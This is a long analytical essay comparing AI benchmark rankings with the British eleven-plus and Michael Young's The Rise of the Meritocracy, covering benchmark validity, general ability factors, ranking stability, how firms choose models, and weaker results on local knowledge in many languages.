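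The most troubling case is BBQ, a test of social bias. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Commercial developers often report BBQ as their only bias test, so a company that uses it as evidence of fairness may mostly be showing that its model reasons well.

Weak agreement between tests of bias doesn't prove that any one of them is faulty, because "bias" may cover several real qualities that aren't correlated. Desai and colleagues also left out tasks with more than one exchange, so their results don't cover the long tasks with tools that now matter to many customers. But neither point easily explains why BBQ agreed better with tests of something else than with other tests of bias.

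AI benchmarks may be even less well validated than IQ tests. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), psychologists who design tests start from the quality they want to measure and check that the questions fit it, while benchmark makers mainly want to rank models and put more emphasis on breadth and difficulty. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks which found that more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. The review also found that slightly less than half had no reported argument or evidence that they were valid.

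Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li want the standard of proof to rise with the harm a mistake could do. This is a sensible rule for buyers as well as designers. A benchmark that is good enough for choosing a model to draft emails may not be nearly good enough for choosing one to advise on medicines.

### Path dependence

Path dependence means that early choices make the alternatives harder to adopt, so even poor choices persist. If schools give children with high IQs better teaching, as Young's imaginary schools of 1989 did, those children do even better on later tests. Their later scores then seem to confirm the original test, although the teaching partly produced them. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add that teachers' low expectations of Black pupils in the United States can discourage those pupils and so seem correct.

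They argue that AI benchmarks can have the same effect on whole approaches to building models. By one count, seven of eight tasks in GLUE involved matching sequences of text. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, are particularly good at this. High scores attracted researchers, money and specialised software, which produced higher scores, while other approaches fell behind. They write that nobody knows how well models built on Bayesian statistics would perform with the same investment.

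This parallel has the weakest evidence of the three, because nobody can rerun the history with different benchmarks. Transformers also succeeded at many tasks unlike GLUE's, so the choice of test can't be the whole reason they won. Schools are easier to study, as the research on children near the eleven-plus borderline shows. It is still plausible that benchmarks magnify an early lead, though this would set back a line of research, whereas the same effect in a school leaves a particular child with less teaching.

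### Whether a finite set of tasks can stand for general ability

Raji and colleagues take their title from a *Sesame Street* book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks for "visual understanding" or "language understanding" are likewise presented as covering far more than any benchmark could.

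They do not object to benchmarks as such. In the 1980s, researchers on speech recognition and machine translation began to compete on shared data under a neutral referee. The tasks were narrow, and anyone could ask whether the test resembled the practical job. In their account, the trouble began when researchers applied this method to general abilities, which have no particular job to check the test against.

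ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, is one of Raji and colleagues' two main examples. One of its creators later described it as an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". Its categories, which ranged from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach", came from WordNet, an English word database built for a different purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. When other researchers searched for images in Hindi instead of English, the pictures of weddings and spices looked very different. Raji and colleagues argue that enlarging the collection would not solve this. They recommend tests for specific jobs and, for broader questions, other methods such as studying a system's errors or trying to make it fail.

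Every examination is finite, so being finite doesn't by itself make a test useless. A sample of tasks can represent a much larger set if that set is well defined and the sample is fairly drawn. The margin of error for a benchmark of 500 random tasks depends on these conditions, and it applies only to the kind of tasks the tester sampled. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that require language understanding, so nobody can draw a fair sample from it. The argument is therefore stronger as an objection to how researchers choose tasks than as a proof that no set of tasks could ever be adequate.

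A defender of general benchmarks could also borrow an argument from Spearman. If models that do well on one varied set of tasks do well on nearly all others, a modest set can indicate general ability without covering every kind of task. Desai and colleagues found close agreement between capability benchmarks, which fits this idea but also makes reasoning and knowledge harder to measure separately.

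Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that AI progresses along a single line. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. Even so, models might fall into roughly the same order on most tests while sharing gaps that no capable person would have. A general score could then help a customer choose between two models but mislead a customer deciding whether to use a model for the job at all.

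### What the wider criticism found

In 2025 Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed a decade of such criticism in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a paper for AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. They started from the paper by Raji and colleagues, went through its references and the later works that cited it, and then did the same for each relevant paper they found. This gave them about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later.

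They sorted the complaints into nine overlapping groups. Four concern the tests themselves: poorly documented data, weak construct validity, a narrow range of tasks and too little attention to the setting in which people will use a model. Three concern the people who make and use the tests, who have commercial motives, game the scores and adopt benchmarks because everyone else cites them. The other two complaints are that models quickly outgrow benchmarks and that nobody can test for dangers they haven't thought of.

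The review illustrates the problem of validity with a model that appeared to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays but was mostly recognising the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. When researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance fell by more than 20%. The review also cites a study that compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed and found no benchmarks for the most urgently requested tasks. A study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks found that only four came with scripts for reproducing the results.

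The review can't show how common these faults are. Eriksson and colleagues looked only for papers whose main subject was the limitations of benchmarks, and left out most papers that introduce or use one. A benchmark that worked well and attracted no complaint would not appear. The review also doesn't independently support the earlier papers, since it began with Raji and colleagues' paper and cites Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li on path dependence. It is better evidence that people from many disciplines have noticed similar problems.

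### How far the arguments support Young's claims

The evidence best supports Young's claim that the measure is narrow. The choice of GLUE's tasks, the missing medical benchmarks and the mislabelled bias test all show people treating a limited score as a measure of something broader. HELM resembles the Chelsea Manifesto in that both give up a single ranking to take account of several values.

These papers only indirectly support the claim that the test makes mistakes and that its results are hard to undo. A test with poor validity will presumably select some of the wrong models, but none of them measures how often that happens. Their argument about path dependence is about how benchmarks and research methods persist. It doesn't show that a low score follows an individual model, as failing at eleven followed a child.

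Path dependence is more directly relevant to the claim that money and effort go to whatever the test measures. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give a plausible mechanism for it, though they can't say how much better the neglected research would have turned out.

Eriksson and colleagues cite findings that a handful of elite institutions introduced the dominant benchmarks. Branford and Kraft argue that high scores bring well-funded laboratories prestige and trust, which they can use to shape what everyone else works on. On this account, the winners who entrench themselves are companies and universities rather than the class of people Young had in mind.

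These authors barely address Young's claim about the dignity and leadership of the rejected, and none argues that a low score humiliates a model. Branford and Kraft come nearest when they describe researchers on less common languages, who must either chase benchmarks designed mainly for English or see their work overlooked. Those researchers lose standing, but much less than the rejected in Young's book, and they can still speak for themselves. Ashenden (2026), in *What Michael Young actually said*, thinks the book is enjoying a second life because of its revolt against the elite, but this literature has no counterpart to that revolt.

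These critics also do not take up Young's fear of accurate tests, since better tests would resolve most of their complaints. The argument from thick concepts is the exception. Even with a perfect measure of reasoning, someone would still have to decide how much reasoning should count relative to honesty, cost or care for the user.

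## The case that benchmark rankings are good enough to select on

Young's narrator gives a good defence of intelligence testing that doesn't depend on showing that the tests measure intelligence. He agrees with critics that no test can measure all-round intelligence, because he thinks there is no such thing. He says psychologists were looking for the qualities a child needs to benefit from higher education, and used the word "intelligence" for convenience. In his view, they could have called their papers "Idiocy tests" and it would have made no difference. He judges the tests by whether children with high scores went on to do well at grammar school, at university and in later life, and on the whole, he says, they did.

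In testing terms, the narrator gives up construct validity and relies on predictive validity. He also argues that the alternatives were less fair. Education authorities had more applicants than grammar school places, so they had to choose. An authority that dropped intelligence tests had to fall back on written examinations, or on teachers' reports if it dropped those too. He says old-fashioned examinations favoured children from cultured homes, and teachers unconsciously favoured children of their own class. He calls intelligence tests, by comparison, "the very instrument of social justice".

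This defence doesn't answer Young's fear of accurate tests, but researchers can check both its parts against evidence. Defenders of AI benchmarks use similar arguments.

### Tests and teachers' judgments

Young thanks the sociologists Jean Floud and A. H. Halsey in his acknowledgements, and the narrator's remark about research on class and selection probably alludes to their work. With F. M. Martin, they had studied how boys got into grammar schools in prosperous South West Hertfordshire and in Middlesbrough, which depended on iron and steel. Fletcher (1991) quotes their results at length in *Science, Ideology, and the Media*. The book defends Cyril Burt, the psychologist on whom the Spens committee relied, against later charges of fraud, so Fletcher had reasons to welcome findings that favoured intelligence tests.

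In both areas, almost every boy with the necessary minimum IQ won a place, whatever his father's job. Boys from different classes still had markedly different chances of getting in, but Floud, Halsey and Martin found that measured intelligence accounted for nearly all of the difference. This surprised them, because the authorities also used head teachers' judgments and gave heavy weight to tests of English and arithmetic. The researchers looked for bias, especially among borderline cases, but found no sign of it in the heads' judgments and nothing in the English and arithmetic results that would have changed who got in.

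Both areas used the methods the narrator calls unfair, yet the outcome was close to what an intelligence test alone would have given. The intelligence test may have limited how unfair the other methods could be, since a head teacher who marked down a clever steelworker's son would have had to explain the boy's high score.

Hertfordshire soon gave up intelligence tests, which provided a rough check on this explanation. Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates, lists fifteen local authorities that did not use the tests for selection in February of that year. It also records a minister telling the Commons a month later that only five of them, including Hertfordshire, had used the tests before. Floud and Halsey reported in 1957 that the working-class share of grammar school entrants in the Hertfordshire area had fallen after the change. The narrator's argument predicts this fall, but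 a before-and-after comparison in one area can't rule out other causes.

In 1964 the Labour MP Merlyn Rees told the Commons that working-class children's chances fell when authorities dropped standardised tests. He asked the education secretary, Quintin Hogg, to warn authorities that were designing new procedures. Hogg replied that the evidence was small and its significance unclear (Hansard, 1964). Rees then cited J. W. B. Douglas, who had followed a sample of children born in one week of 1946. Hogg answered that Douglas's data pointed to parental encouragement, irrespective of class.

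Even Halsey, who thought intelligence testing helped to preserve the privileges of birth and wealth, accepted that IQ tests had less class bias than attainment tests in English and arithmetic.

All of this British evidence is weakened by the researchers' use of IQ to decide who ought to have won a place. If a child's home affects measured intelligence, places can match IQ perfectly and still be unfairly distributed. Floud, Halsey and Martin recognised this and called IQ "an arbitrary criterion of ability". They also found that class still affected how long boys stayed once they were in grammar school. In South West Hertfordshire, more than half the sons of professional and business men left with the Higher School Certificate, the examination at the end of the sixth form, compared with just over a quarter of the working-class boys.

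The best evidence on tests and human judgment comes from *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* (Card and Giuliano, 2016), which studied how a large Florida school district chose children for gifted classes. State law required an IQ of at least 130, but the threshold was 116 for children who were still learning English or were poor enough to qualify for free or reduced-price school lunches. Until 2005, children normally took the IQ test only if a parent or teacher nominated them. Black and Hispanic children made up 60% of the district's third-graders but only 28% of those in the gifted programme.

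In spring 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a non-verbal reasoning test that took less than an hour. Children who scored high enough qualified for the full IQ test with a psychologist. The IQ thresholds stayed the same, and parents and teachers could still nominate children. Card and Giuliano compared two year groups before the change with two after it, about 78,000 children in 140 schools.

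| Third-graders | Gifted before | Gifted after | Rise in odds, adjusted for trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3% | 5.5% | 45% |
| Poor or learning English | 1.4% | 4.3% | 174% |
| Neither | 5.1% | 6.6% | 11% |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% | 118% |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% | 74% |
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% | 12% |

After adjustment, the increases for white children and for children who were neither poor nor learning English were small enough to be due to chance. Among the poor and the English learners, the newly found children had about the same average IQ as those whom adults would have nominated, and a fifth of them reached 130. But their marks in reading and mathematics were lower, which suggests that parents and teachers had been looking for good schoolwork. The district suspended the screening in 2010 to save money, and by 2011 the share of children identified as gifted had returned to its level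 before the screening.

Two other papers offer similar evidence. *Detection of High Abilities* reports that, in its sample, a half-hour group test identified many more able pupils, including girls, than nomination appeared to. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability* cites findings that giving every student a college admission test raises the number who go on to further study and can narrow the gap between rich and poor.

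The Florida study supports the narrator on one important point, because human judgment missed many qualified children, and missed poor ones most often. But the district defined giftedness largely by IQ, which gave a reasoning test a built-in advantage over a teacher's impression. Card and Giuliano didn't examine in their study whether the newly chosen children did well in the gifted classes. The district also still consulted parents and teachers before making its final decision. Its experience better supports testing everyone to supplement human judgment than letting a score decide.

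### Rankings that hold on a new test

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt and his colleagues make a related argument for AI benchmarks. They think a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are misleading. A customer choosing between two models mainly needs the ranking.

If a new test is harder than the old one and turns each old score $s$ into a new score $f(s)$, the ranking cannot change as long as $f$ always increases with $s$. Two models that scored 76 and 70 might now score 65 and 58, so the old scores overstated what both could do but still put the better one first. The ranking changes only if the new test is harder for some models than for others, or if two models are so close that chance can reverse them.

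The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers had compared their models on the same test images for years, and many worried that they had gradually fitted the models to those images. To check this, Benjamin Recht and colleagues gathered new test images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them.

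Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the version of the new test meant to match the original most closely. But a model that was one point better on the old test was typically more than one point better on the new one. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old images, later gains on the old test should have shrunk or vanished on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the progress had been real.

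They also made an easier version, using images whose labels human annotators mostly agreed on, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses. None of the thirteen models that had led the old ranking by this measure moved more than one place. Four pairs of neighbours swapped, and the old scores within each pair had differed by no more than a tenth of a point. Scores fell by only half a point to one point on this version, so a stable order is less surprising than it would be after a large drop.

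The five-guess rule is a rather odd way to measure recognition. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have several plausible labels, and gives the example of a dog sitting on a street. A model that guesses two kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign may get no credit, although every guess is reasonable. Even so, models rank in much the same order whether researchers allow one guess, allow five or accept every plausible label. The sizes of the gaps between them depend more on the rule.

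Recht and colleagues had tried to change only the particular images. Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt went further in 2024 with ImageNot, a dataset about as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it in other ways. They took six well-known model designs that had each improved on earlier ImageNet results and trained them on the new images. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports that absolute performance dropped a lot but the ranking stayed stable, and that each design brought a similar improvement on both datasets.

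Six designs can be ranked in 720 orders, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But these six were successive milestones in the field, with clear differences between them, which makes them much easier to rank than competing products released in the same season.

Rankings also predict performance less well on tasks that differ more from the benchmark. *LOVM* (2023) examined how to choose a vision model for a particular dataset without first testing every candidate on it. Ranking the candidates by ImageNet accuracy gives the same order for every dataset, so it missed real changes in which models did best. Methods that also used a written description of the task caught more of these changes, particularly for unusual images and for tasks other than classification.

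For language models, the ImageNet results are encouraging but don't settle the question. Salaudeen and Hardt compared six designs trained on the same data, whereas customers compare finished products whose developers each chose their own training data. If one developer gave its model a lot of practice at the kind of problem in a benchmark and another didn't, the two models' order may reverse on the next test. Desai and colleagues found close agreement between capability benchmarks and weaker agreement between safety benchmarks. This indirect evidence suggests that a customer can put some trust in a general capability ranking, but shouldn't expect a model's place on one safety test to hold on another.

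### One number for many abilities

The agreement between capability benchmarks suggests that models, like people, have a general factor. Statisticians look for one by asking how much of the variation in many scores a single hidden quantity could account for. In the simplest version,

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, measured in standard deviations from the average, and $g_i$ is the model's general ability on the same kind of scale. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how closely scores on the benchmark track general ability, and $e_{ij}$ covers everything else, including chance and the model's particular strengths. General ability accounts for a share $\lambda_j^2$ of the variation in scores on benchmark $j$, and any two benchmarks $j$ and $k$ should correlate at about $\lambda_j \lambda_k$.

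*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied this method to 156 language models and ten widely used benchmarks, using scores from Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. If that factor alone explains the correlations between benchmarks, even the two with the lowest loadings had a correlation of nearly 0.6. The factor's share of the variation is well above what is usual in people, so the tendency to be good or bad at everything looks stronger in AI models.

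*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) compared models on eight kinds of task in Danish and also found that one component accounted for 75% of the variation. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation across twelve tests. But one factor did not fit their data well, and they needed a second, weaker one for specialised knowledge and for reading and writing.

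An earlier analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found less unity, identifying three factors that it called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX scored highest on language modelling but were mediocre at the other two. That study covered only 29 models, all now old. Models may have become more uniform since then, or the popular benchmarks may have become more alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* leans towards criticising the benchmarks, and treats the strong factor as a sign that many of them measure the same thing.

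A strong general factor helps someone choosing a model because a few varied benchmarks can stand in for many, and the weights in a composite index matter less for the broad order. But a factor that explains 75% of the variance predicts individual scores less precisely than that figure suggests. Suppose scores on some benchmark typically differ from the average by ten points. Even if you knew a model's general ability exactly, your prediction of its score would typically be off by five points, because the square root of the remaining 25% is one half.

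The factor also helps least when the candidates are close in general ability. The 156 models included both weak and strong ones, whereas a bank's shortlist may contain only four of the best. Suppose those four differ in general ability only a quarter as much as the full set, but differ as much as ever in their particular strengths. General ability then accounts for about 16% of the variation among them, down from 75% in the full set. A single score is therefore good for removing weak candidates from a long list, but much less useful for choosing among the few that remain.

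Critics can also ask where the factor comes from. If a psychologist tested children aged from four to sixteen together, the older ones would do better at nearly everything, producing a huge general factor that mostly reflected age. Size may play a similar part in language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews the study of 29 models and notes that the study's comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Size could therefore account statistically for about half the variation in that factor.

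Another explanation is that developers train their models on much of the same public text, and a laboratory that prepares its model for one well-known benchmark probably prepares it for the others too. The full title of Ilić and Gignac's paper asks whether their factor indicates artificial general intelligence "or achievement", meaning what a model has been taught rather than a general capacity to solve problems.

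Young's narrator would say that none of this matters as long as the scores predict success. He has a point about size, because if larger models are better at most work, a customer who chooses by a score that partly measures size loses only the higher cost of running the model. Shared preparation is a more serious problem, because it could make benchmarks agree without making models better at a customer's work. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind won't separate real ability from preparation or other score inflation. Researchers need results from outside the benchmarks to do that, just as the narrator needed to know how children did at grammar school and afterwards.

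### What would replace the scores

The narrator's argument about alternatives also applies to AI. A company that ignored benchmark scores would still have to choose a model, and would probably rely on the supplier's reputation, marketing, or the opinion of an expert it trusted.

Each of these has faults. A reputation rests on past models and may be a poor guide to a new one. Marketing staff choose which examples customers see. An expert can notice things that no benchmark covers, such as a tendency to give up on tedious work, but few experts have used more than a handful of models for the same job. All three methods also favour well-known companies. A small laboratory with an excellent model is like the bright Florida child whom no adult thought to nominate, and a good score on a public test may be its best chance of being noticed.

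The comparison with Florida also shows which scores deserve the most trust. Screening worked there because every child took the same test, including those nobody had recommended. Independent testers are similar when they run many models under the same conditions. A laboratory that picks the benchmarks for its own announcement is more like a parent nominating a child.

A trial on the company's own past cases is probably more informative than a public ranking or an expert's opinion. But the company can't afford to run a proper trial of a hundred models, so it needs a cheaper way to draw up a shortlist. The Florida district used its short test for that purpose. Children with high scores went on to a longer examination by a psychologist before the district decided whether to give them a place.

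## The case that models are too unlike pupils for the comparison

Someone could accept every criticism of benchmarks and still think Young's book has nothing to do with AI, because Young was writing about children. Among published work, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* comes closest to this view. It argues that people make an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing a model is, when they read its score on a human test as strong evidence of a human-like trait. A child and a model may both score 80% on a reasoning test, the child by reasoning and the model partly by having seen similar questions in training. But the paper recommends better tests for AI, so it doesn't object to choosing models by score.

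Nobody seems to have published the argument that Young's critique fails for AI systems because models are not pupils. A sceptic would have to build it from the differences between the two, some of which support it much more strongly than others.

### Humiliation and lost spokesmen

Young's claim about dignity concerns people who understand what their test results mean. His narrator describes children of the elite who fail one examination after another until they "can fool themselves no longer", then leave homes with open fires and bespoke cooking for council houses and manual jobs. In a footnote, the narrator recalls a cartoon in which a psychiatrist tells a patient that he doesn't have an inferiority complex but is inferior. Writing as himself in 2001, Young said that people can easily become demoralised when the successful look down on them "so woundingly".

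Unlike a pupil, an AI model has no childhood home to miss, and nobody has shown that a low ranking wrongs it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026). Even if some models have moral status, it would take a further argument to show that a poor test result, rather than something like cruel treatment, harms them.

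Young's claim about spokesmen fits models even less well. He thought selection took away able people who would otherwise have "continued to identify with the class from which they came" and spoken for it. Low-scoring models are not a class with shared interests that a high-scoring model might have defended.

Young also complained about the winners, writing in 2001 that people who believe they rose on merit can be "insufferably smug" and feel entitled to whatever they can get, whereas people who owed their position to a parent at least knew it. A model can't reward itself for a high score, but the people who build and own it can reward themselves, and they can also lose money when a rival does well. In July 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored close to the best American models. Until then, the top open-weight model (one whose learned values anyone can download)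 on the Artificial Analysis index had come from another Chinese laboratory, Zhipu AI. Zhipu's shares fell 35.1% between 15 and 17 July (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*), a heavy but ordinary commercial loss for shareholders. Taboga attributes the pattern to the arrival of another credible supplier, but warns that other news also moved markets in those days.

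The sceptic is therefore right that Young's moral claims don't apply to the models themselves, and any moral complaint about benchmarks has to be about people.

### Retesting and switching

A child who failed the eleven-plus had little chance of moving to a grammar school later. By contrast, anyone with access to a model can retest it, on the same questions or new ones. If its answers vary at random from run to run, averaging four runs halves this random error, though it doesn't correct for badly chosen questions. Testers also replace old benchmarks, so a low score on one soon stops mattering.

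Retesting a model just gives the buyer a better estimate of its ability, but in Young's book retesting also affects the people who take the tests. The narrator presents the tests every five years as a comfort, and newspapers publicise the few people whose scores change a lot in middle life. But people who fail a retest also lose an excuse for their low scores.

Buyers can also switch to another model. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of AI chat assistants in late 2025 and found that 82% of the 170 who gave complete answers used at least two. The respondents came mostly from technology forums and professional networks, so they probably switch more readily than most people.

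Companies find switching harder, because they connect a model to their own data, write instructions tailored to it and build other software around it. Two US House committees investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The food delivery company DoorDash told them that it would need about six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Taboga cites a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

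The committees expect much more trouble. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing Chinese models once they are established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. They base this on the experience of replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment in telephone networks. DoorDash's estimates suggest that a company can replace its models much faster if it knows where they are, but it may not know. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, and this became public only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

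Losing six months of engineering is a nuisance for a company, but a child at the wrong school could lose years of education. The sceptic's argument is stronger on this point too, at least for buyers who can see what they have bought.

### How far scores decide what people use

Education authorities used the eleven-plus to allocate grammar school places, and a child could not attend without one. No comparable authority obliges a bank to buy the top-ranked model. If other considerations regularly outweigh the scores, errors in a ranking should do less damage than errors in the eleven-plus did.

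The report from the two committees' chairmen, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November, suggests that they do. In a seven-month investigation, the committees obtained documents from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, including records of the companies' own evaluations. They concluded that American businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models because these are "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive with leading American systems". Companies thus consider price and ease of customising alongside performance, and may choose a model that is good enough over a better one. The chairmen want Washington to support an American alternative, so they have a reason to stress how attractive the Chinese models are, but the companies' behaviour fits their explanation.

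Other research found buyers ignoring scores even when the higher-scoring model was also cheaper. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes work by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, handled nearly 80% of the traffic. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (a token is roughly a word), against 23 cents for open models. Nagle and Yue calculated that customers who switched from closed models to higher-scoring open ones could have cut their costs by more than 70% and raised benchmark performance by more than 14%.

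Customers who cared only about scores and price would have switched. Nagle thinks some who stayed had good reasons, such as the cost of rebuilding their systems or worries about security, while others wrongly believed that open models performed badly or would expose their data. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, takes heavy use of expensive models as a sign that people will pay for quality or trust. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if customers notice qualities that benchmarks don't measure.

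The pattern soon changed. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in one week of January 2026 to 23% in one week of July. Their traffic nearly tripled, but everyone else's grew more than fifteenfold. Customers can evidently move quickly. But OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models, and it handles only about 1% of global spending on running them.

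Several other things affect which models people choose. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) points out that no single model dominates at any price, as one would if the most capable model at each price took all the demand. *Learning From the Best* (2026) studied 66,909 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found that popular ones had longer documentation and more code examples. Good documentation may attract users, or developers may write more of it for models that already have users. Awan and colleagues found that people went to ChatGPT for its interface and to DeepSeek on a friend's recommendation. They could not detect a difference in satisfaction between ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, but Claude and DeepSeek each had fewer than sixty users among the respondents, so the study could have missed a modest one.

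Scores still matter. The House committees list near-frontier performance among the reasons for adoption, and a company has to learn about a model somewhere before it can consider the price. Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers after Kimi K3 came out because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Customers seem to treat scores mostly as an entry requirement and to choose among the models that meet it based on price, trust and convenience. This gives scores less power than an eleven-plus result, but a good model that falls just short may never get a trial.

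The eleven-plus also gained much of its power from convenience rather than from the 1944 Act, because authorities with too many applicants needed a quick way to choose. A purchasing department with a long list of models has a similar need, even if its managers are free to ignore the leaderboard.

### Sorting children and building models

An education authority with a thousand candidates for two hundred grammar school places had to choose from those thousand, although coaching changed them a little. An AI developer that dislikes its model's score can change the training data, add practice problems or reward different answers, and release a new model a few months later.

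The closest parallel in Young's book is a hoped-for treatment to raise the intelligence of unborn children. Conservative leaders want it to go to the children of the elite, on the principle that "those who already have should have more". Even the narrator, who welcomes nearly every other advance, says the slower society is to apply this one, the better.

Developers can train a model to have the trait a benchmark measures, which seems to be a reason to worry less. If the trait is useful, customers get better products. Improving one model also takes nothing from the others, whereas the teachers in Young's grammar schools were unavailable to the children in secondary moderns.

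But developers have limited staff, money and computing power. A month spent raising a coding score can't be spent on, say, training the model to express uncertainty. If a published table shows customers only the first improvement, every developer has a commercial reason to choose it. Classes selected by the eleven-plus for arithmetic and verbal reasoning still contained kind children, brave ones and good musicians, because families and chance had produced those qualities regardless of the test. AI models also pick up a good deal that nobody planned, but their developers control much more of what they become. If all the developers neglect the same quality, even a wise buyer won't find a model that is strong in it.

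Young worried that a narrow school test leads to over-investment in one kind of pupil. The difference between pupils and models may strengthen that worry, because a narrow benchmark can influence what kinds of model exist.

Taboga describes one way in which a tested ability can grow without the rest. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copy learns what the stronger model does in situations that model gets into, but has less practice at recovering from mistakes of its own. Suppose it departs from the stronger model's behaviour with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, independently of the other steps. Over a task of $T$ steps, the probability of at least one departure is

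$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^T.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in two hundred, a twenty-step task goes off course about 10% of the time and a five-hundred-step task about 92% of the time. Not every departure ruins the work, but a copied model is less able than the original to correct itself. A benchmark of short tasks would therefore show the copy nearly matching the original, and a customer with long tasks would be disappointed. Taboga thinks it is unsettled how much of a strong model's value distillation can recover.

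A developer that learns of a weakness in a model can also work on it in the next version, whereas a school that discovered what its test had missed could not remake last year's pupils. Whether developers' ability to build the trait being tested makes a narrow test more or less harmful depends on whether anyone tests for the neglected qualities and whether buyers look at the results.

### Who bears the cost of a bad ranking

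The eleven-plus harmed the children it put in the wrong school, whereas a ranking that puts the wrong model first harms the people who use that model, who often didn't choose it themselves. According to IANS, Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. If a guest gets a poor answer, only Airbnb can change the model.

The people most at risk are those unlike the people the benchmarks were written for. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, while earlier benchmarks of this kind had covered at most 44. The questions came from school and university examinations, professional qualifications and local licences such as driving tests in 86 countries. The researchers also had an AI model translate every question into English, to see whether a model failed because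 of the language or because it didn't know the answer.

They distinguished facts about a region that are well documented worldwide, such as major historical events, from knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices or traditional instruments. These are the average percentages of correct answers for five of the models, where guessing would give about 25%:

| Model | All questions, original language | All questions, in English | Well-documented regional facts, original language | Mainly local knowledge, original language |
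|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 70.2 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 59.9 | 60.7 | 68.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 58.6 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 43.1 |

The ranking depends a little on the language. Qwen beats Gemma when the questions are in English but loses to it when they are in the original languages, so a company that tested only in English would pick the slightly worse model for customers who use other languages. But the order of the models mostly stays the same across languages. Gemini, the best overall, scored below another model in 36 of the 91 languages, and the difference was statistically significant in only eight.

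The drop between the last two columns is much larger, at 11 to 16 points for the three strongest models and about 20 for the other two. Harder questions may explain some of it. Still, users who ask about local matters get worse answers from every model in the table, and switching models helps only partly. A wrong ranking harms these users less than the weakness all the models share.

Scarce training text probably explains much of that weakness, but benchmarks can prolong it, because developers have little reason to improve results they never see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that languages with little digital text remain "systematically understudied and underoptimised" because benchmarks focus heavily on English. It cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

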